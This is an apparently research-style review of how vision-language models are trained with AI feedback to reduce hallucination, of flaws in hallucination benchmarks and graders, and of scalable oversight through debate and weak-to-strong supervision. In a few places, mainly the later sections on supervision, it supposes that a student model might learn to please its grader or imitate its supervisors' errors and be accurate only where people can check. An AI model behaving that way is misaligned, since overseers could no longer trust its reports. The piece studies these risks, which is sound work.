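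If shared blind spots limit training, errors should fall most where $f$ is well above $t$, stay about the same where the two are equal, and rise where $f$ is below $t$. Testing this would require labelers with similar overall accuracy, since accuracy explained much of the relation that Goel and colleagues first observed. Researchers would also have to record the cases where none of the student's sampled answers contained a correct claim, because those errors would survive training even with a perfect judge and would otherwise look like shared blind spots.

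## Do better hallucination scores mean fewer hallucinations?

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so most studies measure hallucination with benchmarks. The scores broadly agree with what people find, but hallucination can fall much less than the scores do. RLAIF-V cut LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 81%, while people who checked the model's answers for any kind of hallucination found a 34% drop.

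Yu and colleagues report hallucination rates for 18 models, both on Object HalBench and in a human evaluation. The two rates have a correlation of 0.82, and a model that does ten points better on Object HalBench typically does about five points better in the human evaluation. But there are large exceptions. RLHF-V's student hallucinated objects in 12.2% of its Object HalBench responses and HA-DPO's in 39.9%, yet people found hallucinations in about the same share of their answers (55.5% and 53.4%).

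### What CHAIR counts

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which Object HalBench closely resembles. In the form that most studies now use, its two scores are

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{answers with a false object}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Suppose the kitchen photograph has ten annotated objects. Before training, the student's caption mentions eight of them and two objects that aren't there, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 20% and its coverage is 80%. After training, the caption mentions only five objects, all real. Both CHAIR scores are now 0%, but coverage has fallen to 50%. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports both CHAIR and recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

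Longer captions get worse $\text{CHAIR}_s$ scores even when accuracy stays the same. If each mentioned object has an independent 10% chance of being false, 65% of captions that mention ten objects contain a false one, compared with 41% of captions that mention five. The original formula counted sentences instead of whole captions, which made little difference when captions were one sentence long. Recent studies such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allow captions of up to 512 tokens and count each caption once.

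In Chen and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 14.3% of the objects mentioned in captions were not in the image, and 49.0% of the captions contained at least one such error. *Seeing Through the Chain* reports averages of 8.1% and 40.0% for five reasoning models from 2025. The newer models have a much lower share of false mentions but only a modestly lower share of captions with an error, probably because they mention more objects.

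*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR also needs a fixed list of objects to look for. COCO's list has 80 kinds of object, including microwaves but not kettles, so CHAIR doesn't count an invented kettle. It also doesn't count wrong colors, wrong positions or misread signs.

Studies also disagree about which objects count as present. The 2018 paper combined COCO's object labels with its reference captions, because using only one made the hallucination rate too high. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation* uses the object labels alone. Prompts and images also affect the scores. For the same LLaVA 1.5 7B without further training, Yu and colleagues report that 27.8% of mentioned objects were false and Chen and colleagues report 14.3%, both under the name Object HalBench. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the set-up is the same.

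### Fewer false objects, or just fewer objects?

Studies often report only one of AMBER's two parts, either the discriminative part (yes-or-no questions) or the generative part (descriptions). The generative part gives four scores: the share of mentioned objects that are false, the share of responses with a hallucination, coverage, and how far the hallucinations follow human-like associations. Yu and colleagues used only the discriminative part, which would not show whether a student had started to write less.

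The generative scores let us estimate how many real objects a student stopped mentioning as it mentioned fewer false ones. If a model mentions $C$ of every 100 annotated objects, and a share $h$ of all its mentions is false, it also mentions about $C\,h/(1-h)$ false objects. The table applies this formula to Chen and colleagues' reported results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The estimates are rough because AMBER's scores are averages over many images. POVID, one of the methods in the table, creates its rejected answers by distorting images or editing correct answers.

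| Training | Real objects mentioned, per 100 annotated | False objects mentioned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 4.1 |
| SIMA | 47.4 | 3.2 |
| POVID | 50.1 | 2.6 |
| OSCAR, three rounds | 45.7 | 2.2 |

OSCAR's student dropped about two real objects for every false one, which is still much better than the roughly twelve that shortening captions at random would have removed. The student apparently learned to leave out objects it had low confidence in. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, since a missing object may matter more than an invented one to someone who can't see the picture. POVID removed about three quarters as many false objects as OSCAR's student did, without losing any real ones.

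The student trained with RLAIF-V also seems to mention about as many objects as it did before. It mentioned 50.4% of AMBER's objects when OPA-DPO's developers retested it, and untrained LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 49.6% in Chen and colleagues' test, although the two set-ups may differ. Naming fewer objects is therefore probably not the main reason RLAIF-V's hallucination rate fell.

Object coverage doesn't measure detail, however. "A banana" and "a ripe red banana with a brown spot" mention the same object, but DCScore would count the extra details in the second description.

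### POPE's wrong labels

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO images, such as "Is there a microwave in the image?" Each image has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image. The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions.

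The answers are easy to score, but they don't show what the model writes when nobody asks about the object. When LLaVA-1.5 invented a clock and then denied there was one, POPE would have recorded only the correct denial. POPE's main score, F1, also favors models that tend to say "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67%, though it is right only half the time.

Many of the labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all the images by consensus.

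| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

COCO's annotators made mistakes, such as labeling a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and missing people behind glass. Other cases were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear that some annotators labeled as a bear. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already reported both mistaken and ambiguous labels and offered a corrected version of POPE.

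The label errors help models that say "yes" too often, because a model that accepts an absent object is marked correct when the label is also a wrong "yes". Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 with the original labels but came tenth with the corrected ones, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Even by the original labels, the 26B model accepted an average of 217 of the 1,500 absent objects, compared with 64 for the 78B model.

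Correcting the labels raised the larger model's F1 by 5.4 points and the smaller one's by 1.2, while OSCAR improved its 7-billion-parameter student's result on POPE by 0.35 points. A gain that small, or no gain at all, is weak evidence of whether the student's visual perception improved.

### Graders that cannot see the image

MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error, but its grader, GPT-4, receives only text. It compares the student's answer with a human-written answer and a list of the objects in the image. If neither the human-written answer nor the list mentions the banana's color, GPT-4 has no way to check whether "red" is correct. It may then rely on the same association between bananas and yellow that causes the student's error.

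The grader also changes over time. Xiong and colleagues had to use a different version of GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the original. Untrained LLaVA 1.5 7B scored 1.94 in their test and 1.86 in Yu and colleagues', and RLAIF-V's student scored 3.04 and 2.95, respectively. These differences of almost 0.1 are larger than some reported gains, such as the 0.06 points LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained from a smaller reward model's feedback.

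Yu and colleagues built RefoMB to give a text-only grader more to work with. It has 120 images with three instructions each, and a description of each image that averages 706 words. They produced the descriptions in several steps:

1. GPT-4V described each image six times, each time with a prompt about a different aspect.
2. GPT-4 merged the six texts into a draft.
3. Annotators added missing details and corrected errors.
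4. At least two graduate students checked that each description was complete, and every description went through at least three rounds of changes.

Yu and colleagues decided against using GPT-4V, which can see the image, as the grader because it often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were.

In a reliability test, people reviewed the verdicts on 100 sampled comparisons each from RefoMB and MMHal-Bench, based on answers from six models. They agreed with 96 of RefoMB's verdicts and 85 of MMHal-Bench's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. MMHal-Bench also declared 34 ties to RefoMB's 9, so it was less able to separate the models.

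The figure of 96 may be somewhat too high, because people who are shown a verdict and asked to accept or reject it may agree more readily than people who first make their own choice. Yu and colleagues also ran this test themselves, and two of the six models were their own.

RefoMB has weaknesses too. It instructs GPT-4 to treat each image description as complete, so a true detail that the annotators missed counts as a hallucination. GPT-4V wrote the first drafts of the descriptions and is also the model every student is compared against, so any of its errors that survived the corrections would count in its favor. That would make the students look worse than they are, so it can't explain RLAIF-V's gains. The instructions also promise GPT-4 an extra $100,000 for each additional hallucination it finds, which might encourage false alarms.

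### What happened to other abilities

Yu and colleagues claim that RLAIF-V reduces hallucination "without sacrificing the performance of other tasks". Their evidence is that the student's score on MMStar rose from 33.3 to 35.4. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so a gain of this size could be chance.

Xiong and colleagues tested the same student on nine other benchmarks. The last column shows results for LLaVA 1.5 7B after training on feedback from their own critic.

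| Test | Untrained | RLAIF-V | LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 1.94 | 3.04 | 2.07 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 54.2 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| LiveBench | 45.6 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| WildVision-Bench | 20.4 | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 62.6 | 64.1 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| MME, perception | 1510.7 | 1362.7 | 1500.4 |
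| MME, cognition | 348.2 | 302.9 | 350.7 |

RLAIF-V's student improved on five tests and got worse on the other five. Its MME perception score fell by almost 10%, while the scores of the four other methods stayed within 14 points of the untrained score. So the claim that other abilities did not suffer holds for MMStar but not in general.

Xiong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they had trained their critic with the grading instructions of several of these benchmarks. That could explain why their student did better than RLAIF-V's, but not why RLAIF-V's student did worse than the untrained model. A faulty copy of the model is also unlikely to be the cause, because both teams report the same MMStar scores.

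It is less clear what the student lost. On MME, it may have stopped following the required answer format, as the student trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers did, without its perception getting worse. Format is a less likely cause on MM-Vet, which accepts free-form answers. There, the student may have become less specific or more reluctant to make the inferences the questions require.

The effect on general benchmarks also depends on which model is trained and which model judges its answers. Feedback from LLaVA-Critic lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 54.4, but raised the 72-billion-parameter version's score from 63.7 to 67.1. When GPT-4o judged the smaller model's answers instead, its MMStar score fell from 61.7 to 59.0, although its MMHal-Bench score rose. A developer who reported only one general benchmark could have found a gain or a loss, depending on the benchmark.

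### Does COCO inflate the gains?

COCO provides images for POPE, CHAIR and much of the training data. Yu and colleagues took prompts from COCO and from VQA v2, whose questions are about COCO images. Even if no image appears in both training and testing, the student is trained on the same kinds of scenes and objects that the benchmarks test.

OSCAR is a stronger case, because it rewards captions that agree with COCO's labels, and CHAIR then grades them by those labels. If the student had mainly learned COCO's labeling habits, it should have improved much less on AMBER, which has its own annotations. Chen and colleagues' results allow a comparison:

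| Student | Fall in captions with false objects, COCO | Fall in responses with hallucinations, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR 7B | 44% | 45% |
| OSCAR 13B | 88% | 74% |

Most of the improvement carried over to AMBER, so overlap with COCO can explain only a small part of it. But both tests mainly cover common objects, and neither shows that the student would do better on X-rays, circuit diagrams or unusual animals.

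### Does the grader favor students of its own family?

A student model trained on GPT-4V's preferences might learn to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly, without hallucinating any less. This is plausible because multimodal judges prefer fuller answers, which a student can learn to write.

Silkie, which learned from GPT-4V's ratings, offers a small test of whether that feedback inflates gains when GPT-4 is the grader. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 32.3% of Silkie's answers, the same rate as for RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter student. In the human evaluation, which included the MMHal-Bench questions, people found them in 54.1% of Silkie's answers and 44.5% of the RLAIF-V student's. GPT-4 thus seems to have graded Silkie more leniently than people did, but it was similarly lenient with Qwen-VL-Chat, the model Silkie was trained from. Training lowered the rate by 6.2 points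 in GPT-4's grading and by 6.9 points in the human evaluation, so there is no sign that GPT-4V's feedback inflated the gain.

LLaVA-Critic's results on MMHal-Bench are also evidence against a large effect. Xiong and colleagues trained the critic on 7,600 examples that used the benchmark's grading instructions, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers, yet its feedback raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's score by only 0.13 points. These two cases can't rule out a bias on other benchmarks, but CHAIR, POPE and AMBER avoid the problem because they don't need a language model as grader.

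### When a benchmark has nothing left to measure

Object HalBench can measure little further improvement in the trained OmniLMM. When the model chose the best of 16 answers, people found fewer hallucinations, but the benchmark's response-level hallucination rate stayed at 4.5%.

POPE has the same problem even with corrected labels. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models correctly answer more than 90% of the questions about present objects and more than 90% of those about absent ones. They recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has the same format but asks about absent objects that a model is more likely to report as present.

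A benchmark that isn't too easy can still be unreliable. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) found problems with the reliability of existing hallucination benchmarks and with their validity, meaning whether they measure hallucination at all. It used two reliability checks from psychological testing. The test-retest check repeats the same test to see whether a model gets the same result. The parallel-forms check does this with an equivalent version of the test, for example by changing a question about whether the banana is red to one about whether it is yellow.

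### Results on models of 2025

RLAIF-V made its large gains on models from 2023 and 2024. *Seeing Through the Chain* applied RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO to five reasoning models from 2025 and compared them with a new method, C3PO. C3PO first trains a model on shortened versions of its own reasoning, then on preference pairs in which Qwen3-VL has corrected the reasoning. The table shows averages over the five models.

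| Training | Captions with false objects | Mentioned objects that are false | Accuracy on AMBER's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 8.1% | 82.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 39.8% | 7.9% | 82.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 39.2% | 7.7% | 83.2% |
| C3PO | 36.7% | 7.3% | 84.2% |

RLAIF-V made almost no difference on average. On R1-Onevision, the share of captions with false objects rose from 36.7% to 39.0%, but the test had only 300 images, so the increase was seven captions.

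The large reductions seen with LLaVA 1.5 may not recur with a newer student, but this result doesn't show that feedback from peers has stopped working. If the researchers used pairs from RLAIF-V's published dataset, as they did for C3PO's starting data, the five models learned from other models' answers instead of their own. The peer-feedback method also judges only answers, while these models write out their reasoning first, and errors in the reasoning often carry over into the answer. The researchers were also promoting their own method.

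Unlike most earlier evaluations, the one in C3PO reports the number of words and sentences per image alongside a sentence-level hallucination rate. To measure this rate, GPT-4 compares each description with detailed human annotations. C3PO lowered the rate by 14% on Orsta-R1, one of the five models. The trained models also generally wrote longer descriptions, so they had not simply learned to say less.

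### What would make a claimed gain credible

No single benchmark can rule out all of these problems, but a modest set of measurements could:

- **Coverage and length.** The study reports real and false objects per image, together with the number of words, before and after training. It also tests the untrained student with an instruction to mention only what it is sure of. If that instruction works as well as the training, the student has learned caution and nothing more.
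- **Human evaluation.** People check the answers for every kind of hallucination without knowing which model wrote them. Detecting a fall from 45% to 35% takes about 370 answers from each model for an 80% chance of success. With the 146 answers in MHumanEval, the fall would have to be about 16 points. RLAIF-V's two students improved by more than that (22.6 and 17.1 points).
- **New images and harder questions.** Some images come from sources that played no part in training, and the questions include attributes, relations, text and objects outside COCO's list. People check a sample of the labels.
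- **An unrelated grader.** If a language model grades the answers, it comes from a different family than the judge that supplied the feedback. Every model in the comparison gets the same version of the grader.
- **Several general tests.** At least one requires short answers in a fixed format and at least one accepts free answers, so that a loss of format can be told apart from a loss of visual ability.
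- **Repeated training runs.** The study trains the student several times with different random seeds and reports the spread, since many published gains are no larger than the differences between two teams' scores for the same model.

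## What do these results imply for supervising perception beyond human ability?

Some researchers hope that feedback from models will help train systems that see more than people do. Yu and colleagues call AI feedback "a promising way to guide super-intelligent models beyond human performance", citing earlier work on text. Xiong and colleagues hope their critic will lead to "superhuman alignment feedback mechanisms". Neither team tested whether feedback from models can train such systems. Yu and colleagues used labelers that were stronger than the student model or identical to it, and Xiong and colleagues' critic learned from GPT-4o, GPT-4V and human preferences.

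There is a reasonable argument that people could supervise models whose perception exceeds their own. A future model might write a report on a medical scan that no doctor could have written, but a doctor might still be able to check it one claim at a time. Open models from 2024 could similarly check single claims in captions they judged poorly as a whole. If the doctor rejects false claims more often than true ones, the preference pairs will tend to favor the more accurate report. A model trained on these pairs could then become more accurate than the doctor, as some text models did with weaker supervisors.

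To supervise perception beyond human ability, the weaker party must be able to check the student's claims, and its mistakes must differ from the student's. The student must also already represent the truth in some form, because a preference between two of its answers can't supply a fact that neither contains.

People still seem to be better judges of ordinary images than models are. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, cite accuracies on Multimodal RewardBench 2 of 75 to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for people. The best-known examples of perception beyond expert ability come from specialized medical networks.

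### Claims people can check with effort

Some details are hard to see in a full image but easy to see when magnified. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) used such details to create questions about the full image. A vision-language model described the same region twice, once in the full image and once in an enlarged crop. A text model then picked out details that appeared clearly only in the second description, such as the color of a distant runner's shoes, and wrote questions about them.

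Several models each answered every question ten times from the crop, and Shen and colleagues kept a question only if every model agreed with the proposed answer often enough. They also removed questions that models could answer without any image. Two people then chose 1,000 questions for a benchmark without editing them. The best of 28 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 61.1% from the full images, and only five models scored above 50%.

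When models chose wrong answers, they tended to pick ones that other models had given from the full image. This suggests that models fill in missing details with similar guesses, so a second model given the same full image may repeat the student's mistake.

Training on 9,000 of these questions improved students with 4 and 9 billion parameters. On O3-Bench, which combines perception with reasoning, the larger student gained 11 points. Both students did better on all 14 benchmarks than copies trained on another set of questions about the same images. This shows that better access to an image can make feedback useful, but it was not weak-to-strong generalization, because much larger models helped write the questions.

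Claim-level checking helps most with details like these, because a person checking a claim such as "the runner on the right has red shoes" knows where to zoom in.

Blind users already rely on models to describe things they cannot see. A sighted person can check the models' claims, but replacing that person with another model is risky. *VIABLE* (2026) tested model judges on assistance for visually impaired people and found that they struggled to identify detailed errors and had systematic biases. Where safety matters, it advises against using such judges without scrutiny to evaluate answers or provide rewards. Requiring the judge to explicitly extract visual evidence improved its diagnoses, though the tests relied mainly on errors the researchers had inserted.

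### Testing whether a judge can see the evidence

A developer needs to know which claims a judge can check. One test changes the image so that a false claim becomes true. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40 and the text says 60. If the developer raises the bar to 60, a judge that reads the chart should change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban call their measure the Verdict Grounding Score:

$$\text{VGS} = \Pr[V(\tilde{x}) \ne V(x)] - \Pr[V(x^{+}) \ne V(x)]$$

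Here $V$ is the judge's verdict on the same text, $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one, and $x^{+}$ is a re-encoded copy with the same content. If the verdict changes for 45% of edited images and 5% of re-encoded ones, the score is 0.40.

A judge that uses the image can still score low if it fails to notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also measure how often the judge, when shown the original image, prefers a correct text to one with a visual error. If this rate is 65% in the example, their assumptions imply that the judge reads the original detail correctly 20 percentage points more often than the edited one (0.65 − 0.40 − 0.05).

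In the main tests of nine judges, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details that it could read. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision caught essentially every inserted error in a set of 22 science questions but had a VGS of 0. Eight of the nine judges came from an older generation of models. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest average score (0.70) and detected 87% of inserted errors.

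Developers could test human judges in a similar way, by inserting errors into reports and counting how many the judges catch. But developers can do this only when they know the truth, so the test can't show whether people can judge features that nobody can verify.

### Claims that need another measurement

Neural networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't do reliably by looking. Splitting a report into claims doesn't help here, because "This is a woman's retina" is already a single claim. A specialist who guesses gives labels that are right about half the time, so the student model can't learn from them.

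When a model predicts a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, developers can check the prediction against the patient's record. Claim-level checking is useful for separating the claims in a report that a specialist can check by eye, such as visible bleeding, from those that need a record or a test. Once those records or test results exist, developers can train on them directly. The networks that predict sex from retinal photographs were trained this way, so their success doesn't show that feedback from a weaker judge can produce superhuman perception.

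Weak feedback might make labels obtained by measurement more useful. Burns and colleagues trained text models on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the models' internal signals. The classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 72% without the training on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. The weak labels apparently made the correct answers easier to extract. If this carries over to images, developers could combine cheap human feedback with expensive measurements, though the experiment doesn't show how many measurements they would need.

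### Claims that nothing available can settle

Suppose the only photograph of a car shows a blurred number plate, and the car and its records no longer exist. A model may infer the number from faint patterns, but nobody can confirm it. People can reject a number that is impossible or contradicts the rest of the model's report, but several plausible numbers may remain.

When people can't check a claim, the scoring rule strongly affects what the student learns. RLAIF-V's method counts rejected claims, so if people accept everything they can't disprove, the student can invent details they can't check without penalty. If they reject everything they can't confirm, the student learns to leave out details that only it can see. Letting people answer "unknown" avoids false labels but provides no evidence about whether the claim is true.

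Developers would have to train the student on claims that people can check and hope that its accuracy carries over to claims they can't. Burns and colleagues tested a similar transfer by training models on easy problems with correct answers. In chess, this improved average performance and often helped on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, the trained models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy text problems often did well across the full range of difficulty.

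These experiments measured transfer from easy to hard problems, all of which had known answers. A student might also learn to tell which claims people can check, and training would then encourage accuracy only on those.

### Why people differ from weak models

Burns and colleagues point out that their results with weak models could be too optimistic about human supervision, partly because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. A student could then do well in training by imitating people's judgements, including their mistakes, instead of reporting what it detects. In their text experiments, the largest students copied fewer of the weak models' errors, but those students had not learned from large amounts of weak-model output the way language models learn from human text.

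Burns and colleagues also tested this with artificial errors. Some came from weak models that used only part of the information available to the student, which made the errors easy to imitate. Others were random. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

Vision-language models may be especially prone to this problem because they learn from human captions and labels, so they can pick up annotators' mistakes, such as those in COCO, before feedback begins. If doctors regularly overlook a faint sign of disease, a student model that detects it could still learn to leave it out of its reports, as a doctor would.

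Image models can copy weak labels even when the labels come from another model instead of people. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, trained CLIP on a weaker vision model's labels for 345 kinds of common objects. With the usual training methods, CLIP often performed close to the weaker model's level. Their method did 3.67% better than strong alternatives. It kept CLIP's encoders fixed and learned one vector per category, starting from CLIP's vector for the category's name. The training method can therefore affect how much of its own knowledge a stronger model keeps when it learns from weak labels.

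The second difference is that the large text models may already have seen the tasks, or similar ones, during pretraining. Human captions rarely mention visual features that people can't see, so a vision-language student would have to discover those features from the images.

Burns and colleagues give some evidence that this is possible. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The students were DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. Burns and colleagues left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on their output.

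| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | After training on AlexNet's labels | After training on correct labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out visual distinctions that a model learned without category labels. But people can recognize ImageNet's categories, and the experiment involved no written answers. A vision-language model must also connect what its encoder detects to words, which may be difficult for features that people have never described.

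### Giving the judge help

A person who can't check a claim alone might be able to judge arguments about it. In a debate, two models defend different answers. In consultancy, one model tries to convince the judge, who asks it questions.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested both with a judge that couldn't see the image. Four vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each answered questions, and when two models disagreed, each argued for its own answer. The judge, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, read their descriptions of the image and two rounds of arguments, then chose an answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions where the models disagreed.

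| Vision-language model | Alone | Judge's answer after consultancy | Judge's answer after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The large gains for the weaker models partly reflect the judge siding with a stronger opponent. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four models, is more informative, but debate beat consultancy by only 0.6 points for that model. In consultancy, the other three models convinced the judge more often than they were right.

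Adhikari and Lapata also trained models on the judge's reasoning and tested each on a dataset held out from its training. Reasoning from debates raised LLaVA-OneVision's average accuracy from 63.2% to 67.5%, while reasoning from consultancy raised it to 65.0%. A judge that cannot see the image can therefore produce useful training data for a model that sees it. However, the judge was much larger than the debaters and had been trained to reason, which may have helped with the mathematics and college-level questions. LLaVA-OneVision could also learn from Qwen2.5-VL's arguments. Adhikari and Lapata caution that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with a false description.

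Other studies also point to risks in relying on a single adviser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included multimodal tasks and found that debate beat consultancy, which uses a single adviser, on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks without this information gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with human judges in which many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

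Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but the success rate fell in all four games as the supervised model became stronger.

### An experiment with a restricted labeler

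Researchers can imitate superhuman perception by giving the student a sharper image than the labeler. ZoomGain's images would be suitable, because many of their details become clear only after magnification. The experiment would have four steps:

1. The student describes each image at full resolution. The labeler receives a reduced copy in which some details are no longer readable.
2. People use the full image to mark the student's claims as true or false. The researchers keep these answers for scoring and use them to measure which claims the labeler can judge.
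3. Separate copies of the student learn from the same pairs of answers. The labels come from the restricted labeler judging whole answers, the same labeler checking single claims, the same labeler with help from a debate, and people with the full image.
4. The researchers test each copy on new images, with separate scores for details that the labeler could and couldn't see. They also count how many true details each copy mentions.

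Students trained on labels from people who see the full image set the ceiling. Suppose the restricted labeler answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student trained on its labels answers 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The performance gap recovered is then 0.6, or 12 of 20 points. But if the student already scored 70% before training, the feedback added only two of the ten points available. The comparison therefore needs the untrained student's score, because the student starts with better information than its labeler. Having an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 questions per student, or fewer if the analysis compares the students question by question.

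Improvement on details the labeler couldn't see would be evidence that accuracy transfers beyond what the labeler can check. If the student improved only on details the labeler could see, or stopped mentioning the ones it couldn't, feedback on checkable claims would not be enough.

A second version would withhold expertise from the judges instead of resolution. People without medical training would judge claims about retinal photographs, and specialists' diagnoses and patients' records would provide the correct answers. Including claims about the patient's sex would test a feature that even specialists can't see in the photographs. This version would come closer to testing superhuman perception than the first, because human captions rarely describe such features.

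Researchers could also test the effect of imitation by first training one copy of the student to predict the labeler's verdicts. If that copy then learned less from the same feedback than an ordinary copy did, experiments with weak models would probably make human feedback look more effective than it will be.
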